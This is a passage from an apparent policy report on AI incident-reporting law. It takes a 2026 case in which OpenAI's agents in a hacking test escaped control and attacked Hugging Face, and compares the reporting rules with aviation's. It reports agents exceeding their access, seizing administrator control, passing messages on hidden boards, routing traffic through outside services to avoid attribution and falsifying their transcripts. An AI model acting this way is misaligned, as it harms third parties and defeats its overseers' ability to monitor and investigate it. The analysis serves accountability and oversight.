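| An alert leads staff to the hacking test | 27 June | 28 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| Staff find that someone has administrator control of the package server | 5 July | 6 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
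| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 12 July | 14 July | 16 July | 26 July |
| Hugging Face discloses the breach | 16 July | 17 July | 19 July | 21 July | 31 July |
| A new alert starts OpenAI's investigation | 19 July | 20 July | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |
| OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the breach | 20 July | 21 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

Replacing California's 15-day deadline with New York's 72 hours makes the report due 12 days earlier, while counting from the date in the first row instead of the last makes it due 55 days earlier. The 55-day difference is an extreme case, because OpenAI has no evidence that some of the internet access in late May was connected with the later attack. But even the two most defensible starting points, 5 July and 20 July, are 15 days apart.

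Under the Code, the deadline would most naturally run from 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. It had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation. A Code signatory would then have had until 25 July, a Saturday, so a drafter counting in days should say whether weekends extend the deadline. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, before any of the reporting deadlines counted from 20 July would have passed.

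The clock could instead start on 5 July. By then staff had found an unauthorised user account and unauthorised software on the package server, which amounted to administrator-level control. A 15-day deadline would then have expired on 20 July, one day before OpenAI's public disclosure, and a 72-hour deadline on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

A report on 8 July might have prevented the attack, though not by warning the victim, since nobody yet knew there would be one. OpenAI had rebuilt the server by 6 July, believed it had closed the hole, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. An official who read this might have asked why the tests were running again before anyone understood what the agents had done, or might have accepted the repair. There was also very little time to ask, because the agents reached the internet by a new route shortly after midnight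 UTC on 8 July.

The date that applies depends on which incidents the law covers. If it covers only attacks on other companies, OpenAI had nothing to report on 5 July because the attack hadn't happened yet. If it also covers a model taking control of its developer's own systems, the earlier date applies. Requiring developers to report near misses would therefore improve early warning more than shortening the deadline.

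### Speed and accuracy

Early reports contain mistakes, and deadlines that are too short can make this worse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that if deadlines assume a company has already finished its root-cause analysis, they will lead to premature, unreliable reports or an unrealistic burden. The Forum is an industry body representing companies that would have to meet the deadlines, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but its point is still a good one. To explain why its agents behaved as they did, OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and test runs, which no company could do in 72 hours, and found that some training exercises had rewarded cheating.

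Little evidence measures how bad the trade-off is. No AI regulator appears to have published figures for how many incident reports arrive late or need correcting, and CIRCIA can't provide a comparison until companies start reporting under it. California's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027, but the law doesn't require it to cover lateness or corrections. The state couldn't calculate a meaningful revision rate either, because amendments are optional and a company that didn't amend its report might have left errors uncorrected.

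The incidents of 2026 give some examples of how an early account differs from a later one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, within days of the attack. It correctly described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent and identified the flaws in the company's dataset handling that let the agent in. It reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, and said that the company was still assessing the damage. OpenAI's later account adds that the agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face also didn't know which model was behind the attack when it published the notice, but the notice was still useful because it told customers to replace their access tokens.

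Anthropic's first account of its own break-ins was also sound on what its models had done, but the company revised its explanation about six weeks later. In both cases the companies established the events quickly but took longer to establish the causes, which suggests that a first report should be limited to events.

A deadline also takes up the time of people who are busy stopping the incident. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six sets of software containers that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Writing a detailed chronology that morning would have been a poor use of their time. A three-sentence notice to a regulator would have taken almost no time, provided that somebody else had the authority to send it.

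AI is probably reducing the time it takes to produce a decent first account of an incident. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and did in hours what it said would usually take days. It had to use an open-weight model on its own servers because commercial models refused to process the attack data, but a developer investigating its own models wouldn't normally have that problem. California's 15-day deadline may therefore already be longer than a well-equipped company needs.

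### Reporting in stages

Rules usually ease the conflict by splitting the report. Under the Code, the first report contains what the signatory knows about the events, the harm and the signatory's own response. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with the root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolution. NIS2 and the nuclear rules follow the same pattern with different intervals. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a full report would interfere with containing the incident, developers send a plain notice first and a thorough report once the incident is over or officials request it. They would reserve the fastest deadlines for a small group of the most severe incidents, and think events like the July hack could have a later deadline.

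The Code's stages would have worked fairly well for the July hack. If OpenAI had filed on the last permitted day, 25 July, its first update would have been due by 22 August and its second by 19 September. METR's finding that agents had falsified some of their transcripts came out on 26 August, too late for a single 15-day report but in time for the second update.

All three American states let a developer amend its report if it learns more, but none requires it to. If a company reports a deception incident in New York within 72 hours, writes that one agent was involved, and finds a month later that there were hundreds, it does not have to correct the report. Changing "may" to "shall" for important new facts would turn these laws into staged reporting systems with very little redrafting.

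Staged reporting works only if companies can be wrong in the first report without much risk. The Code lets signatories report "to the best of their knowledge" and tells them to record what they don't yet know. Illinois prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption should usually cover an early estimate that later proves wrong.

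The final report is due 60 days after the incident is resolved, and the signatory is the first to judge when that is, which weakens the deadline. The Code treats an incident as resolved once the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm and to assess and reduce the risk. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Counting from 29 July, a final report would have been due on 27 September, but OpenAI was still rebuilding its security and could have argued that the incident remained open. A drafter could add an outer limit, such as six months from the first report, by which the company must file its root-cause analysis or explain to the authority why it can't.

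The Code also lets a signatory cover several similar incidents in one report if they happen within the reporting period, as long as the report meets the deadline for the first incident. This is sensible for AI because hundreds of agents may do much the same thing in a weekend, and officials would learn nothing more from separate reports.

### What a report must contain

California requires a report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. New York requires the same four items. Illinois requires its agency to set up a reporting mechanism that includes all four, but the sentence that binds developers omits internal use, probably by oversight.

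For the July hack, a developer could have complied by writing that between 11 and 13 July, agents in an internal hacking test broke into another company's servers, and explaining in a sentence why this met the definition. It wouldn't have had to name the model or the victim, or say whether the attack was over. That would be enough for an official to follow up by phone, which is all a first notice needs to allow. But California never requires anything more, and the section of SB 53 on incident reports doesn't expressly let OES demand it.

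The Code's list is much fuller. Signatories report:

1. when the incident started and ended, as nearly as they can tell;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. what material shows the model's involvement;
6. what they have done or plan to do in response;
7. what they recommend that the authorities do;
8. the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed;
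9. any related patterns from monitoring after release, such as data on near misses.

The first seven items belong in the initial report, and the last two can wait. The seventh is easy to overlook but is the most useful for early warning. A developer that knows its agents have stolen credentials or found an unknown flaw in common software can tell the authority whom to alert. In July, OpenAI told the maker of the package server directly about the first flaw, and an authority could have passed such a warning to other companies running the same software.

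Neither the list of four items nor the list of nine includes the date on which the company learned of the incident, although all these deadlines depend on it. An official reading a report that contains only the listed items therefore can't tell whether it is on time. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has separate boxes for the date of the incident, the date and time of its detection, and the date on which the company realised that it was reportable. An official can see from these whether a delay came from poor monitoring or from slow legal review. Every AI reporting law should require the same information.

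The other gap is that the ninth item covers only patterns that signatories detect during "post-market monitoring", which the Code defines as monitoring from a model's release onwards. The signs that OpenAI saw in May and June came from training and internal tests. They might still belong in the chain of events, if the company recognised the connection. Arnold and Llerena want developers to be asked directly whether they had seen similar incidents that should have alerted them. They also want to know how the developer detected the breach, how long that took, how hard the test environment was to escape, what pressures the task put on the model, and what protections would be in place before the next test started. The Code's root-cause analysis covers some of this, and SB 53 covers none of it.

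On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for reports on general-purpose models. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes it as a means of showing compliance with Article 55, with fields that follow the Code's list. act legal notes that one would expect staged reports to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which implies that the template lacks one. The draft form for high-risk systems has such a field.

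Standard fields are important because they let an authority compare reports from different companies. CISA redesigned its voluntary cyber-incident form in November 2026 partly for this reason. According to Mascellino, the new questions use a common framework for describing attackers' behaviour, and the agency expects better data to help it connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face learned they were investigating the same attack when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found. An agency with comparable reports from both companies could make such a connection even if they never spoke. California's free-text statement would make such a comparison difficult.

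### Logs and identifying the agent

A root-cause analysis depends on logs, which are computer records of what ran, when, and under whose account. For AI agents, it also depends on identifying which agent took an action and which model it was running on (attribution). Under the Code, attribution also affects the deadline, because the reporting period doesn't start until the signatory knows that its model was involved.

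The July hack showed how hard attribution can be, even for the company running the agents. Many of OpenAI's workloads logged in to the package server with the same shared credential, so the login alone couldn't identify an agent. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator control using signing keys and code that the earlier attackers had left behind. An investigator who assumed that the same intruder had returned would have blamed the wrong model. Agents had also sent traffic through outside services, including one that takes screenshots of websites, so a victim would see requests from an ordinary public tool. Because of the falsified transcripts, investigators couldn't simply read what each agent had done.

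GovAI recommends that reporting laws require more reliable attribution of agents and specify what data developers must preserve. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which would need the same data. Attribution could mean giving each agent its own credentials, labelling its requests to outside systems, and keeping the logs where agents can't reach them. Protecting the logs is a practical concern, since the agents on 19 July obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

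The data are harder to specify in a statute, because the useful records change with the design of the systems. A law could name the purpose, which is to let an investigator reconstruct each agent's actions, and leave the list of records to a regulation. It can safely set how long companies must keep the records. The Code's five-year period covers the information that signatories gather about incidents. Raw logs from before anyone noticed a problem are more at risk, and the Code notes that such information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company becomes aware. OpenAI traced the agents' first unexpected file on the package server to 20 April, 91 days before it linked them to Hugging Face. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the earliest records. A minimum of a year would have been ample here, though storing every action of many thousands of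 agents costs money and may expose trade secrets or users' data to theft.

None of the three states' reporting provisions requires developers to preserve anything about an incident. Illinois makes large developers keep their audit reports for as long as a model is in use plus five years, and any information they redact from published documents for five years, but its section on incidents has no such requirement. When OpenAI took the compromised package server offline on 5 July, its staff saved the contents so that later investigators could study them, but the reporting provisions would not have stopped a company from wiping the server.

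## What aviation reporting systems show

After a crash or certain serious incidents, American aircraft operators must keep the wreckage, the recordings and every internal document about the event until federal investigators take them or release them. None of the three state laws would stop an AI developer from wiping a server after an incident.

Aviation combines mandatory reports for serious events, voluntary reports for mistakes that may have hurt nobody, and independent investigators for crashes. Each works differently, so a legislature that wants to copy aviation for AI has to decide which parts to copy.

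### Mandatory reports

The American rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), known as Part 830. Operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, of every accident "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available". An accident is an event between boarding and disembarking in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged.

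Part 830 defines these terms in detail. An injury is serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours or breaks a bone other than a finger, toe or nose. Dented skin and the failure of a single engine don't count as substantial damage.

Operators must also notify the NTSB of twelve kinds of serious incident, including a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, an airline flight taking off from the wrong runway, and the loss of more than half of the cockpit's electronic displays. Most can happen without injuring anyone. One entry covers near misses in which a pilot has to obey an automatic collision warning to avoid a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft, so the rule describes the near miss by something the crew can observe.

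Part 830 defines an "incident" as anything that affects or could affect safety, but it requires notification only for the events it lists. An AI law could also list the events that developers must report. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that someone had administrator control of an internal server. If a law had listed that kind of event, OpenAI would have had to notify an authority six days before its agents broke into Hugging Face, without anyone having to judge how dangerous the agents were.

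The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires individuals as well as companies to report. Pilots, air traffic controllers, aircraft designers, mechanics who sign off repairs and ground crew must report certain occurrences within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the authority, so a report can take about six days to arrive. If its analysis finds an actual or potential safety risk, the employer must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. The authority monitors the company's corrective actions and must ensure that it does more if they are inadequate.

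The AI laws don't specify whose knowledge starts the reporting deadline, and naming the people who must report would help with this. Under a rule like the EU's for aviation, the OpenAI engineers who noticed an improvised message board in May would have had three days to report it to a designated person, and the company would have had to analyse it. This would work only if such message boards were on the list of incidents that must be reported, or if engineers used a voluntary reporting system, which the EU regulation also requires every aviation company to have.

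The list is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015). It is much longer than the American one and includes bird strikes, hard landings and every rejected take-off. Mechanics must report a significant malfunction of a flight recorder, which is comparable to a developer finding that its monitoring had been off. Both the list and SB 53 use "loss of control" without defining it. Pilots largely agree on what the term means for an aircraft, but AI researchers have not agreed on what it means for a model.

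### Why NASA receives pilots' reports

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into Mount Weather in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew and the air traffic controllers had misunderstood each other about when the aircraft could descend. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. Those pilots told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

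AI developers could repeat this failure. GovAI points out that the EU's reporting rules don't require developers to share lessons from incidents with one another.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and licenses pilots, started a reporting programme in May 1975. The FAA realised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA to act as a third party, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA runs it, while the FAA still helps to fund it and promises immunity to people who report.

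Anyone working in aviation can send ASRS a report about an unsafe event or a hazard. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* quotes the FAA's policy on immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation during the previous five years.
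- The person sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Two analysts, usually experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) within five working days. They combine reports about the same event and sometimes call the reporter for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify a person or company, returns the strip with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original. NASA says that ASRS has never revealed a reporter's identity.

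ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 8,841 a month, and by the end of that year it had received more than two million in total. About 7% of reports go into the public database, according to a 2018 AOPA article. When analysts see a hazard, they send an alert to whoever can fix it, but NASA cannot order a repair.

| System | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Protection for the reporter |
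| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part 830 (US) | Aircraft operators | Accidents and twelve kinds of serious incident | Immediately; written report on an accident within 10 days | None in Part 830 |
| Regulation 376/2014, mandatory (EU) | Listed professionals, then their employers | Occurrences on the Commission's list | 72 hours at each step | Broad, except for wilful misconduct or gross neglect |
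| Regulation 376/2014, voluntary (EU) | Anyone who sees a hazard | Events and hazards outside the mandatory system | None for individuals | The same |
| ASRS (US) | Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others | Unsafe events and hazards | 10 days to qualify for immunity | No fine or suspension, on four conditions |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* explains why aviation needs more than one reporting system. It reviewed nine industries and found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two aims call for opposite designs. A voluntary system in which people report directly to a regulator fails if they expect fines. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including its own employees.

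The AI laws differ in how far they separate receiving reports from enforcement. The European Commission does both, receiving developers' reports through its AI Office and issuing the fines. California is closer to the arrangement between NASA and the FAA, because OES receives the reports and the Attorney General enforces the law. But state agencies may share the reports, so a California developer has much less assurance than a pilot that its report won't be used against it.

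### Whether ASRS makes flying safer

Most of the evidence is individual fixes. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake closed pavement for a taxiway in bad weather. After another, the FAA confirmed that two of its charts showed different directions for circling a radio beacon and arranged a correction. Fixes like these probably prevent some accidents, but NASA's briefing gives no estimate of how many.

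Such an estimate would be difficult to make because in the mid-1970s, just as ASRS began, the FAA also made large airliners carry equipment that warns pilots when they are flying towards the ground. Both changes should have reduced crashes like TWA's, and their effects are hard to separate. In Europe, according to the preamble to Regulation 376/2014, the rate of fatal accidents had stayed "fairly constant" over the previous decade, although an earlier EU directive had already required reporting. That doesn't show that reporting failed, since fatal accidents were already rare, but it gives no sign of a large effect.

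According to NASA, ASRS received about 928,000 reports from 2014 to 2023 and issued roughly 1,560 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports. Before 2014, it issued about one for every 190. Hazards may have become rarer, or more pilots may be reporting routine errors to secure immunity.

The reports can't show how often something happens, because people choose whether to send them. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an article in an aviation safety encyclopaedia, warns that people often treat the data as statistically valid when they are not. The FAA says that some workers have never heard of the programme and others don't think an event is serious enough to report. It also says that flight recorders show even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence, and that reporters may try to play down their own fault. The number of reports fell by 39% in 2020, mainly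 because the pandemic had grounded so many aircraft.

Reporting can be nearly complete for some kinds of event. A study of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, also covered in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, estimated that 91% were reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total. The study did not measure whether reporting made flying safer.

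An AI authority should therefore not rank developers by how many voluntary reports they file. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its own test records. A developer that never searched its records would have had nothing to report and would have looked safer.

### Independent investigators

A separate kind of body investigates crashes. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), normally makes the country where an accident happens responsible for investigating it. Countries that registered, designed or built the aircraft can take part. The investigators must be independent and have unrestricted access to the wreckage and flight recorders. Their only aim is to prevent accidents, and courts and prosecutors deal with blame in separate proceedings.

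In the United States, the NTSB investigates aviation accidents. It can subpoena witnesses and documents, and it recommends changes but can't order them. Congress has barred the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. In the EU, national investigators have full access to their country's occurrence reports and use them to decide which incidents to investigate, so a report of a near miss can start an investigation before anyone has died.

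The EU doesn't require an independent investigation of AI incidents, as GovAI notes, and neither do the reporting duties in the three American states. The nearest equivalent for the July hack was the inquiry that METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI's invitation.

### What METR and Redwood could not examine

OpenAI set the period that the investigators could study, from 26 June to 13 July, or 18 days. This excluded the message boards that its staff had seen in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts did come from those days or later.)

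The two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, their instructions, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the question about the test. METR lists the subjects that the investigators agreed to leave alone:

- how effective OpenAI's safeguards were;
- how far the security breach had spread;
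- how well the company had investigated and repaired it;
- how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training;
- whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

Air accident investigators normally examine an airline's maintenance, training and management as well as its crew's actions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the METR investigators' report but told Mission Local that it hardly discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures". He considers what the company knew, and when, an open question.

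OpenAI also controlled the evidence. The investigators spent six days at its offices, spoke with nine researchers in some depth and could request data, but they couldn't search the company's systems or run the internal model that had led the attack. They saw one transcript from before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from the preceding days. By contrast, Part 830 requires an aircraft operator to keep all the evidence until the NTSB has taken what it needs.

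OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' written reasoning and cut some details of how the internal model had been trained. METR says these cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The NTSB also faces limits on publishing trade secrets, but the company under investigation doesn't decide what the Board may print.

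METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that worry about losing future invitations affected its judgement when drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't face this pressure, because it wouldn't need an invitation.

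The voluntary arrangement had advantages. METR and OpenAI agreed on terms on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI traced the attack, and METR published 28 days later. Under Annex 13, by comparison, countries should finish an accident report within a year if they can. When METR described gaps in its data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more. GovAI accepts that such voluntary inquiries have produced concrete lessons.

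But a company that expects a more embarrassing result can refuse. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI with little success, according to Mission Local. OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents, and the company didn't reply when Forlini asked about this. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation. He can presumably compel answers, but because he is an enforcer, OpenAI's staff have a reason to say as little as possible.

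### Proposals for a statutory investigator

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend evidence-based safety measures. They took the idea from transport, where investigative boards already do this. In September 2026, GovAI made a similar recommendation that extended to sufficiently serious near misses. GovAI also recommended that developers write plans to fix what failed, and that authorities check that developers carry out those plans.

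Cost is an obvious objection to a new agency, because the publicly known AI incidents of 2026 would have given it only a few cases, while transport investigators have a steady supply. A permanent staff might have little to do for months and then face an incident like the July hack, which produced more than a thousand very long transcripts. A legislature could avoid this by giving an existing authority the power to open an investigation, demand evidence and hire outside researchers for each case. METR's team had only three members, so the work doesn't necessarily need a large institution. The EU already has some of these powers, since the Commission can demand documents and obtain access to a model.

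The NTSB lets aircraft makers' engineers work on its investigations under its direction, because the makers know more about their products than any government does. It excludes their lawyers and insurers. This arrangement would suit AI reasonably well, and it would address the objection that only the developers understand their systems, although OpenAI's researchers would have to explain the company's failures to investigators who could publish them.

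### How AI differs from aviation

Anonymity works in aviation because so many people report. ASRS receives about 400 reports every working day, and a report about a confusing taxiway in Los Angeles could have come from thousands of pilots. If an AI authority published a warning that agents had escaped from a hacking test and attacked a company that hosts datasets, readers would know it meant OpenAI. The same problem affects the anonymised yearly summary that OES must produce.

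Under the EU's aviation regulation, anonymising a report means removing any detail from which a reader could infer the identity of the reporter or anyone else involved. With only about five frontier AI developers, removing all such details would often also remove the information that makes a report useful to others.

Most reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) come from pilots and other workers, while the AI laws place the duty to report on companies. A large developer has many engineers, so an authority might be able to hide which of them had reported a problem even if everyone could guess the company. Britain, Canada and Brazil have copied ASRS since 1982, which suggests that the method can work with less air traffic than America has. But even in a small aviation industry, many more people could have seen a given event than work on a single AI test.

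Aircraft are also more alike than AI models. Airlines fly the same types for decades, so a fault that one crew finds in a Boeing 737 matters to every other 737 operator. Each AI developer trains its own models and replaces them often, so rivals may learn little from a weakness in one.

The environments the models run in are more alike, however. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in a package server that other companies also use, and Anthropic's break-ins happened in an environment from an outside supplier that may have other customers. Some behaviour also recurs across companies. METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. Lessons about shared environments and recurring behaviour are probably the most useful to share, and an authority could describe most of them without describing anyone's model.

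Aviation events also have clear limits in time. An accident under Part 830 has to happen between boarding and disembarking, whereas the July hack had precursors going back at least to May. Part 830's definition for drones may suit AI better, because it runs from when someone activates the system for a flight until someone deactivates it at the end of the mission. A drafter could similarly define an agent's run as lasting from launch to shutdown.

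The largest practical difference from aviation is the flight recorder. Large airliners carry recorders that store the same basic data in known formats and can survive a crash. METR's transcripts gave start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, so the team had to reconstruct those times and check its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. Most transcripts were missing small parts. Some agents had falsified entries, and by 19 July agents had enough access to alter the message board before OpenAI copied it the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that they did but can't rule it out.

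There was also too much evidence for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and couldn't rule out that the model had lied.

AI records can include an agent's written reasoning, whereas a flight recorder can't capture what a pilot was thinking. METR learned the agents' motives by reading their reasoning, which may not always be accurate but is still useful to investigators. Dixon and Frase suggest that authorities explore collecting technical data about AI incidents automatically, and a common format for agents' logs would be a good first step.

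### What aviation's record implies for the six tests

Aviation supports a fixed rule most strongly on the test of a clear trigger. Part 830 shows that a law can require reports of dangerous events before anyone is hurt, if it names events a crew can recognise. But the aviation lists drew on decades of accidents, and an AI list would start with a few incidents from one year, so it should probably be short and easy to extend.

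The American rules require an immediate notice and a separate written report ten days later, which supports a similar division for AI. The wording of the ASRS policy is also useful because its ten-day limit can run from when a person "should have been aware" of the violation, so a pilot doesn't gain time by failing to notice it. SB 53 counts from "discovery" and has no such phrase.

Aviation's reporting rules have lasted partly because agencies keep amending the lists of reportable events. The NTSB has amended Part 830 six times since 1988, once to cover drones, and the European Commission has amended the EU list since 2015. The American entry on electronic cockpit displays names the types in use and then adds "other displays of this type", so that new products don't make it obsolete. Six amendments in 38 years would be far too few for frontier AI, and in California the legislature would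 have to pass a law for each one.

An unnecessary report can take little work if the law requires little at first. An aircraft operator must file a written report on every accident, but has to file one on a serious incident that didn't become an accident only if the NTSB requests it. Most false alarms therefore take only a phone call. An agency can also handle many reports. The highest estimate of AI near misses, 1,800 a year, is a small fraction of the number of reports that NASA's analysts screen for ASRS. The analysts can do this because they have long experience of flying and air traffic control, and an AI authority would have to find people with comparable knowledge of machine learning.

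The evidence that aviation incident reporting improves safety is weaker than aviation's reputation suggests. Reports have led to repairs, but the figures don't show how many accidents the reports prevented. The record supports the modest claim that reports help when someone reads them and can persuade others to act. It gives no reason to expect that AI reporting alone would reduce incidents.

Aviation is least useful as a model for checking whether companies comply. When an aircraft crashes or leaves the runway, controllers, airport staff and passengers see it, and many of them have their own duty to report it. But an AI agent can break into a company's database without the company noticing, as happened in Anthropic's tests.

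## Finding out when an incident was not reported

An authority can examine a late report, but if a developer files nothing, the authority won't suspect that a report is missing unless somebody else knows what happened. SB 53 makes unreported incidents harder to detect by keeping reports confidential, so outsiders who hear of an incident can't check whether the company reported it. At the August 2026 hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

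Outsiders can't be sure which companies the law covers, because coverage depends on training computation, which developers rarely publish. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026. If another company had not reported an incident that month, it might have broken the law or had no duty to report.

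### Victims and outside researchers

The public learned of the 2026 incidents from a victim, independent researchers, government testers and the developers, but never from a mandatory report.

Victims have the strongest motive to look for an intruder, but many won't notice one. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security staff, stopped the July attack. But two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them. Victims that do notice see stolen credentials and strange log entries, but these don't show whose model was responsible.

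California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, KQED notes. If those notices had to state whether the attacker appeared to be an AI agent, officials could check whether a developer had reported the same event, and ask questions if none had. This would produce many false leads, because criminals use AI agents too. Officials would also miss intrusions that expose no personal data, since breach laws generally don't cover those.

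Independent researchers published their findings about the German wiki and RubyGems incidents in September, about four months after the events. In both cases the agents had left traces on public websites, but an agent that copies a private database leaves nothing that a volunteer could search. Researchers also can't make a company answer when it disputes their findings, as OpenAI did over RubyGems. In July KQED pointed out that Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had disclosed no similar events, but their silence didn't mean that none had happened.

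### Staff who speak up

An engineer who saw an incident and heard no more about it is better placed than any outsider to suspect that the company never reported it. California's Labor Code prohibits employers from retaliating against employees who tell a government agency or a manager about something they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation. Since failing to report a critical safety incident violates SB 53, the Institute for Law & AI concludes that the code protects any employee who discloses an unreported incident.

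SB 53 adds protection for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can warn of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel, update whoever raised a concern every month, and brief the board every quarter. It's unclear whether the category includes everyone who works on information security or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks.

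Contractors and outside evaluators have no such protection, although developers often hire them to attack models and run safety tests. Irregular, which supplied Anthropic's test environment, was well placed to notice that the environment had internet access. SB 53 would not protect a supplier that lost its contract after reporting such a problem to the state.

The penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the cap for other violations of SB 53. The threat of a private lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent, because an employee can claim damages and the employer bears the burden of proof.

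A narrow reporting trigger also limits which employees are protected. An employee who discloses a missing report is protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the law required one. An OpenAI engineer would have found that hard to show after OES testified that the July hack didn't qualify. Covered employees could have relied on the rule about catastrophic risk instead, but only if the danger met SB 53's high threshold for such a risk.

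Developers file incident reports with OES, but covered employees take warnings about catastrophic risk to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The Attorney General can't tell whether a company reported an incident unless OES shares its files, which SB 53 permits but doesn't require. These rules also don't cover people who talk to journalists. When the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about the July hack, they cited a Reuters story in which unnamed sources said the company had taken a week to notice it.

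### Direct questions and audits

An authority can ask a company whether it has had an incident even if it has no reason to suspect one. A company that has not been asked breaks the law by staying silent only if the incident met the reporting trigger. Falsely answering "no" can be a violation in itself, because the Commission can fine providers for incomplete information and SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

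A legislature could require each developer to state every quarter how many incidents it had considered and how many it had reported, even if the answer is zero. Officials would notice if a quarterly statement was missing, which they can't do with an incident report they weren't expecting. Large developers already have to send Cal OES a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to one portal for both these summaries and incident reports.

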